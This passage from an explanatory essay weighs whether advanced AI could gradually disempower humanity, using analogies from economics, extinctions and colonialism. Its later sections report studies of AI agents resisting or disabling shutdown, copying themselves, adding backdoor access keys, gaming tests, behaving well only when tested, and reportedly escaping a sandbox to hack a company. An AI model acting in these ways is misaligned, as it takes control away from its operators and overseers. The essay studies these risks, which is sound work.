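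David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, defended the argument in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Slavery is a serious counterexample. Owners of Caribbean sugar plantations depended completely on enslaved workers but not on any particular worker, and for long periods many found it cheaper to work people to death and buy replacements.

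China's government likewise depended on its peasants, who were about 80% of the population, and still let millions of them starve. Its need for labour did eventually give it a reason to act. In the summer of 1960 it began sending workers back from the cities to rebuild the weakened rural workforce, but this came far too late for most of the victims and could not prevent another fall in that year's harvest.

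Rich countries, however, spend large sums on pensioners and on people too disabled to work, though employers have little use for their labour. Pensioners can vote, and most workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Those reasons to support pensioners might survive automation. But workers pay for much of this support today, and in an automated economy the money would have to come from somewhere else.

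### Who would own the machines

The most obvious objection is that people would own the AI. If machines did all the work and people owned them, people would receive the profits and could live better than anyone does now. Wiblin raised this objection with Duvenaud. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper with a similar argument, that humans would own all AI systems and so control them.

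In response, Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, who owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution and had excellent political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats owned land when the fastest-growing fortunes came from industry, while people who owned shares in AI companies would already own the new source of wealth. Landlords could also share in the industrial fortunes by investing their rents in successful factories. And most aristocratic families were still far from starvation after they lost their dominance.

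Mowshowitz argues that ownership won't bring control, because people will give AI systems more and more autonomy. Owners who approve every decision will slow their businesses down and lose to owners who don't. He is probably right about the competitive pressure, but an owner can benefit from a business without running it. Someone with a pension doesn't supervise the companies her fund invests in, but she still gets her pension. She relies on a legal system that makes the managers pay her.

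Duvenaud doubts that such a system would last. People would own a vast machine economy they neither ran nor understood, and he says it isn't clear that their property rights would hold. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small share forever, and that it might be very cheap to keep them alive.

He worries more about a later stage, when the machine economy has grown so large that land or energy becomes scarce. Getting richer might not be enough then. Suppose that in the district with 100 sacks of rice, each labouring household's income rises tenfold, from 10 to 100, while each town household's rises a hundredfold, from 30 to 3,000. If the supply of rice stays the same, the price rises to 1,550 and a labouring household's share falls from 0.5 sacks to about 0.06. The labourers could buy far more of anything that machines make cheaply, but almost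 no rice. How serious this is depends on whether AI would compete for the things people need to live, and on whether people could keep some of those things out of the market.

Ownership is also very unequal. Someone who lived on wages and had no savings would collect no AI profits. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that if machines could fully replace workers, inequality would keep growing unless governments taxed capital heavily. Ownership alone could therefore protect some people, but most would also need governments to redistribute the profits.

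### Votes and loyal AI

People could vote for that redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, giving people money, and requiring human oversight of important decisions. But they worry that governments would have less reason to listen to citizens who no longer supplied taxes or soldiers, and that countries which protected human influence might fall behind countries which did not. Duvenaud adds that governments tend not to let people vote on matters they consider too important, and that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

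Duvenaud also expects unemployed people to have more time to protest, and governments to restrict their freedoms because the protests would be disruptive. Wiblin pointed out the tension in predicting that people would lose power because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud accepted that description. He thinks governments tolerate protest now partly because most people have jobs to go to, and partly because an economy that needs workers has to let them move freely. Democracy could plausibly fail this way, but a large, organised public might win what it asked for before any crackdown.

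Mowshowitz agrees with most of the paper but doubts that taxes are the crucial link between people and the state. He puts more weight on people's ability to stop working or to rebel. If he is right, universal suffrage would not be enough to keep people safe in a country with an automated economy and army, because the government could ignore an election result without fearing a strike or a mutiny.

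A third objection is that everybody could have an AI system that worked faithfully for them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would not be enough. Each company's AI might correctly advise it to replace its staff. Each company would get what it asked for, but together they would cut the wages that people live on without meaning to harm anyone, like the townspeople in the rice example.

Loyal AI could still make such problems easier to solve. It could warn people early about where a trend is heading, or negotiate agreements among millions of people that would be too much work to reach without it. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates and better forecasting among the remedies they want researchers to develop. Mowshowitz is pessimistic about these remedies and asks how people who cannot agree to slow AI development could agree to limit AI's use, when every company and country would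 gain by breaking the agreement.

Duvenaud personally estimates a 70 to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. This estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks it most likely that people will gradually lose some influence before AI systems with their own aims take over, or that a faster takeover will come first. The Alanya fishers, who drew lots for their fishing spots, show that people can restrain competition among themselves, but they could enforce the rules because each still had a boat and a place in the fishery. For the same reason, Duvenaud wants people to improve their institutions while governments and companies still have to listen to them.

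## Human expansion as other species met it

Horses lost their place on American farms without anyone wishing them harm. Many wild animals have fared worse. Giant ground sloths lived in the Americas for millions of years, through ice ages, droughts and predators they could not control, but died out after people arrived. Human expansion was another process the sloths could not control, but it differed from the others because people are goal-directed and wanted meat, land and water.

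A process with no leader can still consist of millions of goal-directed parts. Nobody directed human expansion as a whole, or the spread of farming, but each hunter or farmer had a goal and tried another way when the first one failed.

### Extinctions and the arrival of people

Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, estimated when each of 351 mammal species died out over the last 126,000 years. The last fossil of a species is almost always older than its last living member, so they used the typical gap between a species' fossils to estimate how long it survived after the last one. They looked for times when the extinction rate rose, both worldwide and among species that lived in only one region.

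| Region | People arrived (years ago) | Extinction rate first rose (years ago) | Species lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 65,000–44,000 | 65,000–44,000 | 62 of 513 |
| North America | 24,000–12,000 | 21,000–11,000 | 40 of 595 |
| South America | 24,000–12,000 | 35,000–8,000 | 54 of 1,055 |
| Caribbean | 7,000–4,000 | 15,000–5,000 | 47 of 92 |
| Madagascar | 10,000–4,000 | 4,700–1,400 | 21 of 212 |
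| Eurasia | hominins long present | no clear date | 31 of 1,268 |
| Africa | hominins long present | no clear date | 15 of 1,027 |

The match is good but not perfect. South America has few fossils, so its range is very wide, and the Caribbean range begins before anyone is likely to have reached the islands. Two models fit the data for Australia, one with the early rise and the other with a single rise within the last few centuries.

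Africa and Eurasia lost the smallest share of their species. Animals there had lived beside hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) for a long time, perhaps several million years in places, and could adapt as hominins became better hunters. In Australia and the Americas, skilled hunters arrived among animals that had never met anything like them.

Most mammal species are small, so extinction figures for all mammals understate the losses among large ones. About half of all land mammal species weighing over 40 kg disappeared between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, according to *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018). Andermann and colleagues counted 17 species of elephants and their relatives, of which two remain.

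Some researchers blame the climate instead. The last ice age was ending when many large American mammals disappeared, and archaeologists have found too few hunting sites to show directly that people killed off animals across whole continents. But ground sloths on the Caribbean islands survived the same warming and outlived those on the mainland by about 5,000 years, disappearing only around the time people reached the islands.

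Andermann and colleagues also compared human population size and global temperature as explanations for the extinctions. They let the extinction rate depend on one quantity at a time and simulated how many species would have died out over the whole period. The simulated losses matched the real ones with 96% accuracy when the rate depended on human population, and 64% when it depended on temperature. The temperature result was not clearly better than the 59% they got by assuming a constant extinction rate. A model that combined population and temperature did no better than population alone.

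The 96% accuracy score measures how closely the curve of human numbers follows the curve of extinctions, not the share of extinctions that people caused. Both curves rose slowly for a long time and then quickly, so anything else that grew the same way would also fit well. A global temperature curve also can't show a regional drought. The dates for separate regions are therefore better evidence than the score.

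Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) compared extinctions country by country and reached the conclusion in their title, *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) uses DNA to estimate past population sizes of large mammal species that are still alive, and links their declines to the spread of *Homo sapiens*. It covers 742,000 years, including several earlier ice ages, which makes it a better test of climate's role.

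*Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* uses 659 fossil dates to estimate that the continent's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. Hunters lived alongside them for some 500 generations, so the decline may have been too slow for anyone to notice. Climate could still have worsened the decline in particular places, but the evidence that people were the main cause is strong.

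### What people and their animals weigh

A species can lose nearly all its members without going extinct, so ecologists also estimate biomass, the combined weight of a group of living things. Bar-On and colleagues measured biomass in carbon, which makes up about a sixth of an animal's live weight. Converted to live weight, their figures are about 360 million tonnes of people, 600 million tonnes of livestock and 42 million tonnes of wild mammals, including whales.

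The same laboratory has since revised the estimates. The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) gives 60 million tonnes for wild mammals today, down from about 200 million in 1850, and 1.1 billion for people and domesticated animals together. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts wild mammals at 5% of mammal biomass, and by its figures the world's dogs weigh as much as all wild land mammals.

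The numbers for wild animals are rough, because researchers have global population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species and use a model for the rest. Critics using a different method estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species, well over twice the laboratory's total for all land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method implies implausibly large populations, and that ten species make up about 85% of the critics' total. Even if the critics' total is right, wild mammals probably still make up less than a tenth of all mammal mass.

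Bar-On and colleagues say that wild land mammals have declined about sevenfold since before the large extinctions, but they warn that the number before the extinctions is very hard to estimate. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that many people who quote the figure ignore this warning. If there were more large herbivores than Bar-On and colleagues assumed, the decline was larger.

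People expanded the food supply as well as taking wild animals' share of it. With fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops, they increased the total weight of land mammals roughly ninefold compared with 100,000 years ago. Wild mammals still declined, because the new food grew on land that people controlled and went to people and their livestock. Like the labourers in the rice example, wild mammals had no claim on the growing supply and did not benefit from it.

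### Grass, meat and faster ships

People probably hunted most of the large animals to extinction. In the last few thousand years, extinction rates have also begun to rise among smaller animals such as primates and rodents, probably because people cleared their habitats. Andermann and colleagues cite an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity that ranks changes in land and sea use as the main cause of losses today, ahead of hunting and fishing, climate change and pollution. *Holistic understanding of contemporary ecosystems requires integration of data* gives conservative estimates that people have significantly altered 29% of the world's land.

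Hardly any of this required hostility. In the Amazon, pasture covers 70% of the deforested land, according to figures in *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. Ranchers who clear forest for cattle usually have nothing against the monkeys that live there, but the monkeys need the trees that the ranchers replace with grass. Wolves are an exception, since farmers and governments set out to exterminate them, but that conflict was also over food, because wolves killed livestock.

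Prey can adapt to a goal-directed hunter, as sperm whales apparently did to American whalers in the North Pacific. Hal Whitehead and colleagues studied the whalers' logbooks in 2021 and found that the rate at which whalers harpooned the sperm whales they sighted fell by 58% within a few years of their reaching a new area. The whales seem to have learned from one another how to avoid the boats, perhaps by swimming upwind, where sailing ships could not easily follow.

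In the 1860s the Norwegian Svend Foyn put a gun that fired exploding harpoons on a steam-powered boat, and crews could then catch even blue whales, which had been too fast for them. From the 1920s, factory ships that processed whales at sea let whalers hunt all over the Antarctic. The total weight of all marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since 1850, mainly because of industrial hunting in the mid-twentieth century.

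Bacteria also overcome defences, but only when a suitable mutation turns up, whereas the whalers could work out what was stopping them and build something to get around it. Hunters still do this. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* (2026) warns that hunters' growing use of guns threatens primates and other tree-dwelling animals. It estimates that people in the region ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, more than half the estimated weight of all the mammals in the region's forests in 2000.

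### The animals that did well

Cattle make up 38% of the weight of all mammals, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. People maintained herds of cattle because they could own and breed them. Usefulness alone did not protect whales, which supplied valuable oil but had no owner. Whoever killed one got the whole benefit and had little reason to leave any for the following year. A large population also does not show that its members live well. Poultry outweigh wild birds by more than two to one on the central estimate, but farmers typically slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks old.

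Rats, mice and pigeons thrive on human waste and crops, although people have tried hard to get rid of them. Rats breed fast enough to evolve resistance to poison. In 1958, less than ten years after warfarin came into use, farmers in Scotland found rats that could survive it. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports that wild boar have also benefited from human expansion, because it displaced wolves.

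Some animals survived because they lived in places people could not reach or had no reason to visit. Mammoths lived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic Ocean until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after nearly all mainland mammoths had died. This kind of safety can end without warning, as it did for Antarctic whales once whalers had ships that could work there.

People have also chosen to protect some species. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* (2025) compares the mammals now living at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those that probably lived there before. The mammals' combined weight has fallen by 77% at an average site, and the sites that retain the most are in protected areas. The ban on commercial hunting of great whales has allowed only a partial recovery in about 40 years.

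Most of these animals had no influence over whether they survived, which depended on what people wanted, could reach and came to care about. Rats come closest to being an exception, because they survive even where people try to kill them. They can do this partly because they are small, breed quickly and need very little, none of which is true of people.

### Colonised peoples

Unlike animals, people could negotiate with those who took their land. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) suggests that the closest precedent for a very bad outcome from AI is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He presents this outcome as a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible one. His scenario starts much as gradual disempowerment does, with rich and powerful people who no longer need anyone else's work.

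He draws the comparison mainly to show how a whole society can lose its skills. Colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their families, and suppressed rituals, hunting and fishing. Young people grew up with few adults who could teach them the old way of life. Many communities could no longer support themselves as they had for thousands of years, and their members struggled to find a place in the new economy.

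Carvalho thinks AI could cause a similar loss through a feedback loop. Suppose a program can outperform 85% of the people who enter coding contests. Some students decide that coding is no longer worth learning, so the next group of coders is weaker. The same program might then outperform 95% of them without having improved. Employers then have more reason to use it, and beginners have fewer skilled people to learn from.

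His essay also contains a counterexample. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, other players studied its moves and changed how they played. In 2023 a human player beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. But people play Go because they enjoy it, and someone learning to code for the salary has less reason to continue.

The colonial comparison fits poorly in some ways. Colonial governments attacked indigenous cultures on purpose, and in the Americas and Australia imported diseases caused many of the deaths. Carvalho's scenario includes neither. He also describes the danger as a conflict among humans, with the owners of AI in the position of the colonists, so his argument supports the worry about gradual disempowerment more than the fear that AI itself will become a rival.

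Colonial history shows how much bargaining and law can achieve for the weaker side. In 1840 many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain, whose text guaranteed them their land. By 1939, after wars, confiscations and sales under laws that settlers had written, Māori held about 9% of New Zealand's North Island and 1% of the South Island. But their population has grown from about 42,000 in 1896 to nearly 900,000, and since the 1970s they have used the treaty to win compensation and the return of some land, a legal remedy that no animal has ever had.

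### How far the comparison applies to AI

Writers on AI often argue that people decide what happens to chimpanzees, apparently because people are more intelligent, and so people should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Human power may also come more from accumulated culture and technology than from individual intelligence. In many environments, a person with no tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee.

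His main objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI. The difference is large, because a company can test a system before releasing it, change how it behaves or decide not to build it. In that respect AI is more like the dog, which people bred from wolves to suit themselves, than like a new predator that arrives by sea.

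Carlsmith adds in a footnote that whether this control will be good enough is a separate question, and that comparing evolution with current methods of training AI is "somewhat sobering". Natural selection favoured reproduction, for example, yet produced people who use contraception. Training could likewise produce a system with goals other than those its developers were selecting for. Dog breeders had many generations to correct their mistakes, and the dogs never became more capable than the breeders. Carlsmith evidently does not think that being the designer makes people safe, since in 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

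Unlike mammoths, people can also see a danger coming, argue about it and make laws. The Māori example suggests that these advantages help most while the weaker side still has some power to enforce its agreements.

Conservation is a more hopeful reason to doubt the comparison, because it shows that a goal-directed species can change its goals. In little more than a century, many people went from seeing whales as a source of oil to wanting them left alone. But by the time countries agreed to stop commercial whaling, stopping cost them little, because petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced most uses of whale oil and few large whales were left to catch.

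Leaving land for wildlife costs much more, and change has been slower there. Andermann and colleagues would expect about 30 mammal species to die out by 2100 at the present extinction rate. Their estimate rises to 558 when they account for how many species are already in danger and assume that recent trends will continue. They calculate that keeping threatened species from becoming more threatened could prevent hundreds of those extinctions.

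## Whether advanced AI resembles these processes

Markets and human expansion both consist of people pursuing their own goals, with nobody directing the whole. People have mostly lived well with markets, but many large mammal species died out after people arrived. So what these processes suggest about advanced AI depends on whether it would be more like a market or a new competitor. There are serious arguments for both, and some reasons to think the distinction is not sharp.

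### AI as another market or bureaucracy

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think AI is related to markets and bureaucracies, which people have lived with for about two centuries. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) starts from an internet meme that draws large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a "shoggoth", one of the shapeless artificial servants that rebelled against their makers in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Farrell and Shalizi keep the comparison to a monster but leave out the rebellion, because they think markets and bureaucracies are monsters of the same kind.

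Farrell (2023) argues in *Shoggoths amongst us* that a modern society contains far more knowledge than anyone can hold, so it relies on systems that simplify. A price reduces a mass of facts about mines and factories to one number. A bureaucracy reduces a family's circumstances to a category on a form, and an opinion poll reduces millions of half-formed views to a percentage. Similarly, training an LLM turns an enormous body of human writing into a statistical summary, which the LLM uses to produce new writing. All these summaries lose detail, sometimes important detail. On this account, an LLM can't make choices on its own behalf any more than a market can, so Farrell would rather study how LLMs will change the older systems than worry about a revolt.

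In 2025 the two of them published an academic version, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, in *Science* with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to treat the models mainly as intelligent agents.

Farrell acknowledges that such systems can hurt people. People lose their jobs when markets shift, or an office puts them in the wrong category and won't change it. He notes that even Hayek admitted that markets are incapable of justice. He also cites the social scientist James Scott on the "horrific human costs" of states that forced simplified plans on a complicated world, as China's grain planners did. If AI is another such system, it could ruin many people without causing a catastrophe for humanity.

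Shalizi's own summary shows a weak point in the comparison, though. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, he writes that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings", as well as taking in the products of human intelligence. An LLM takes in what people have written, but it does not need people to do its thinking. Markets and states stayed useful to people partly because they depended on them, and the loss of that dependence drives the worry about gradual disempowerment.

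The 2023 essays also describe LLMs that mostly answered questions. Companies now use LLMs to build agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Unlike a price, an agent is goal-directed to some degree, though the LLM it is built on may still be a summary of human writing.

### Why different goals create the same needs

People who see AI as a possible competitor usually rely on an argument that Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom developed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It claims that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

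1. An agent selects actions because they make some outcome more likely. The outcome could be almost anything, such as proving theorems or selling shoes.
2. Most outcomes take energy, computing power, money or materials. Having more of these gives the agent more ways to succeed and a reserve if something goes wrong.
3. An agent that someone has switched off can do nothing more towards the outcome. Unless somebody else would finish the job, staying in operation makes success more likely.
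4. If someone changes the agent's goal, it will stop working towards the old one. Judged by the old goal, that is a loss.
5. People use the same energy and materials, and they can switch the agent off or change its goal. If the agent is capable enough, getting round them may therefore help it succeed.

None of this requires hatred of people or fear of death. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Bostrom's claim that agents with no intrinsic interest in surviving would often still value survival to some degree as a means to other goals. Other lists of these common means, such as the one in *Institutional AI* (2026), add self-improvement. In Grace's example of how conflict can arise, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but the two people are rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

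In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems along these lines, and a much simpler model conveys the idea. An agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* others. Pick its goal at random, so that each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most. Then staying on is its best choice with probability

*n*/(*n* + 1)

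With nine outcomes available to an agent that stays on, that is 90%.

The result depends heavily on how one counts outcomes. After people switch the agent off, the world could still go in many different ways, some of which the agent might prefer. If there are as many outcomes with the agent off as with it on, the probability falls to a half. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has analysed agents with randomly chosen desires more carefully. *The Veto Variable* reports that he found they tend to preserve those desires and keep their options open, but do not tend to preserve themselves. Developers also don't pick goals at random, though how well they can pick them is disputed.

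In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence claim sufficient. He argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the claim, that artificial agents would seek power in ways that disempower humanity, and that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorems establish it. This seems right about the theorems, since an agent that prefers to have more options might acquire a few extra servers and stop there. But the five steps do show that a capable agent, unlike a storm, could come into conflict with people without anyone giving it a hostile goal.

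### Defences against something that plans

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) contrasts a dangerous AI with a nuclear meltdown. A highly intelligent agent could anticipate the actions of people trying to stop it, while radiation may spread but has no intention of spreading and doesn't plan against the people trying to contain it.

Storms don't respond to defences, and resistant bacteria spread only once people are using the drug they resist. An AI that can plan could respond to a defence before anyone used it. It could also take a step that is useless by itself, such as hiding a copy of its software, because the copy would help if people later tried to switch it off. Natural selection can't plan ahead, so it has trouble producing sequences like that.

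Planning also affects what people can learn from tests. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system would have a 20% chance of failing each test. If the system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.2%. But if a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well during it, it will pass all ten, and the chance stays at 10%. Engineers in Bangladesh could learn from each cyclone because measuring a storm surge does not change its size.

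### Firms and states as goal-directed systems

Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) write in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* that human attempts to shape the world are currently "the only goal-directed process influencing the future", and that automating more decisions would change this. They think the change could be gradual, and that people might notice what they had lost only when society already depended on AI systems.

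Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Other animals pursue goals, and beavers have altered many rivers. Firms and states are a more serious test, because they can pursue aims that few of their members share. A firm tracks its profits, drops products that fail, and keeps operating after its founders die. It also collects resources and resists closure, much as the five steps would predict.

The harm can be enormous. The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765. A famine followed in 1769–70. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the Company, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the people had died, yet the Company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. His estimate of the deaths may be too high, but he had little reason to invent the increase in revenue.

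Whittlestone and Clarke could answer that firms and states are themselves human attempts to shape the world. That is a fair reply, but relying on people also limits what these organisations can do, because they have to keep enough people willing to work for them. The East India Company needed people to collect its taxes. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year the British Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown. Even the most ruthless managers of such an organisation also need breathable air and food.

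Grace criticises the argument for AI risk by rewriting it with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future from humans, but few people expect them to. If the reason is that corporations consist of people, or aren't clever or consistent enough, she says, the argument about AI needs to include those factors.

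That is a good criticism of the argument as people often state it, but the argument can be repaired. Being made up of people does seem to restrain corporations, and a company that replaced its staff with AI would lose much of that restraint. The other two explanations concern how capable and consistent AI systems will be.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

Whether AI systems will be consistent enough is uncertain partly because, as Grace points out, "goal-directed" is a vague term. At one extreme is a utility maximiser. It gives every outcome *o* a value *U*(*o*) and always takes the action *a* with the highest expected value:

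Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if it takes that action. A system like this would use any opportunity that was worth its cost. At the other extreme is a thermostat. Grace imagines improving it step by step, first so that it can open the windows, and eventually so that it buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68°F (20°C). The mining empire is alarming, but a thermostat that opens windows is just a good thermostat.

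No real system can carry out the full calculation, so Grace calls everything short of it a pseudo-agent, including people. She thinks useful AI might stay well short of it. A household robot could consist of a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", and keep a house tidy without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidier. Customers might prefer such a robot. She observes that employers often choose staff who predictably follow rules over staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

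Grace also notes that short-term goals give an agent much less reason to gather resources. Someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game she is playing has no reason to start saving for better equipment. Control of the universe is also not worth pursuing for most purposes. Grace says it would help her find romance, other things being equal, but would take an absurd amount of effort. It might take an AI system less, and how much less is an empirical question that arguments about goals in general can't settle.

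These points weaken the claim that any goal-directed AI would try to take over, but an AI could still be dangerous without being a perfect maximiser. The hunters who exterminated the mammoths were pseudo-agents with fairly short-term goals, and none of them was trying to control the planet.

### How persistently AI agents pursued goals in 2026

Several studies from 2026 tested how current agents behave. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to save a long computation before a cost-control system ended it. The agent could export the results and request an extension, or disable the shutdown control. Each task had eight versions, most of which forbade the shortcut, and each model tried every version three times.

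The agents took a shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. They took shortcuts in roughly 17% of their runs, compared with 2% for the other eight models. Making the task impossible by the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. This looks more like an effort to finish the assigned task than general power-seeking. The tasks deliberately included tempting shortcuts, so the rates do not describe ordinary work.

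In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and looked for actions that went beyond the task. An agent setting up secure logins might add a key of its own so that it could get back in later. In some runs, the agent was warned that the operators would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Over 2,800 tasks, after using human verdicts to correct those of the AI judges, they estimated that the rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5% per model. Gaming the tests and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced problems. They do not count the resistance as power-seeking, but step 4 of the argument for instrumental convergence predicts it.

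In harsher tests, AI agents have resisted deactivation and sometimes tried to copy themselves. Cheng Siong Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews such experiments by the AI company Anthropic and two research groups, Palisade Research and Apollo Research. He attributes the behavior to a combination of goals, tools and awareness of the situation, rather than a survival instinct. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up to one set of shutdown tests, which indicated that ambiguous instructions could account for much of the resistance.

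Agents can also stray from their goal, which researchers call goal drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work for long periods, treats this as a separate problem from declining accuracy. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it, but when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch because each action can look reasonable on its own.

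In 2026 agents running on OpenAI models also broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A commenter on philosopher Maarten Boudry's essay *What Does AI Want?* described an attack that ran over a weekend without human intervention, and called it functional self-preservation.

If that account is right, agents can keep up a harmful course of action for days with nobody directing them. It does not show that they had an aim that would have outlasted their task, because an agent might do all this just to finish the task. But an agent with no lasting aims can still do serious damage while it pursues a temporary one.

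On this evidence, current agents don't fit either comparison well. They pursue goals much as a competitor would, but they mostly get those goals from their current task and sometimes lose track of them. That could change, because people who pay for a long job want the agent to finish it. *Learning to Steer* describes training a second agent to detect and correct drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out a drawback to correcting it, since agents' inability to stick to a goal for long currently limits the risk from deceptive ones.

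### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks thinks competition could give AI systems selfish traits even if no designer wanted that. AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy whatever sells.

By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. He imagines two business agents, one with the rule "don't break the law" and the other with "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has all the first's options and some extra ones, so it will tend to earn more, and more companies will adopt it. Similarly, a system that has become embedded in a company's daily operations is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off.

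Selection among AI systems could be fast. In the simple model described earlier, a variant with a 1% advantage needs about 1,400 generations to take over. That would take about 27 years if a generation of AI systems lasted a week, and about two months if it lasted an hour.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich reply that a lot depends on who does the selecting, and they compare AI development with the domestication of animals. Lions evolved in violent competition, but dogs descend from animals that people chose to keep. Developers and customers mostly choose AI systems that are helpful and obedient, so selection could make AI tamer. Both philosophers agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning they reproduced without human supervision.

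In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that success in domesticating animals should not reassure people that they can control AI. Breeders select cattle for milk and dogs for their coats, which has little effect on whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could affect control directly. Müller told HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, that evolving AI systems would be "particularly hard to control". The three also warned that any imperfect attempt to contain such systems would favour those best able to evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

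Boudry answered them in May 2026 in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette. He writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of the article on his own site, takes up their example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps promising versions. People still chose the coding tests that determine which versions survive. He adds that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control.

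The chess example is less reassuring than Boudry suggests. A chess program anticipates its opponent's defences and works around them extremely well, without any evolved instincts. It is harmless because it can only move chess pieces. An agent with a bank account and internet access can do more. *What Does AI Want?* has the same problem. In it, Boudry contrasts the deep, lasting drives of evolved creatures with the narrow, temporary goals of programs. He says a program nobody is using will just sit there, but companies build agents in order to use them.

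His distinction between breeding and running wild answers part of Hendrycks's argument, since people can reject a dishonest product when they choose among competing ones. It works less well where buyers can't see the trait that matters. For example, a company might never find out that its agent breaks the law, or might choose not to check.

Boudry admits that some AI systems will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race that neither side wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and says parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he concedes that people exterminated many large animals, but he calls it a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and "several large and dumb animals". He says feral AI would have to compete with tame AI. That could help a great deal if the tame systems were at least as capable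 and stayed tame. Without them, humans might be more like the large animals than like a parasite's host.

### Cooperation between powerful rivals

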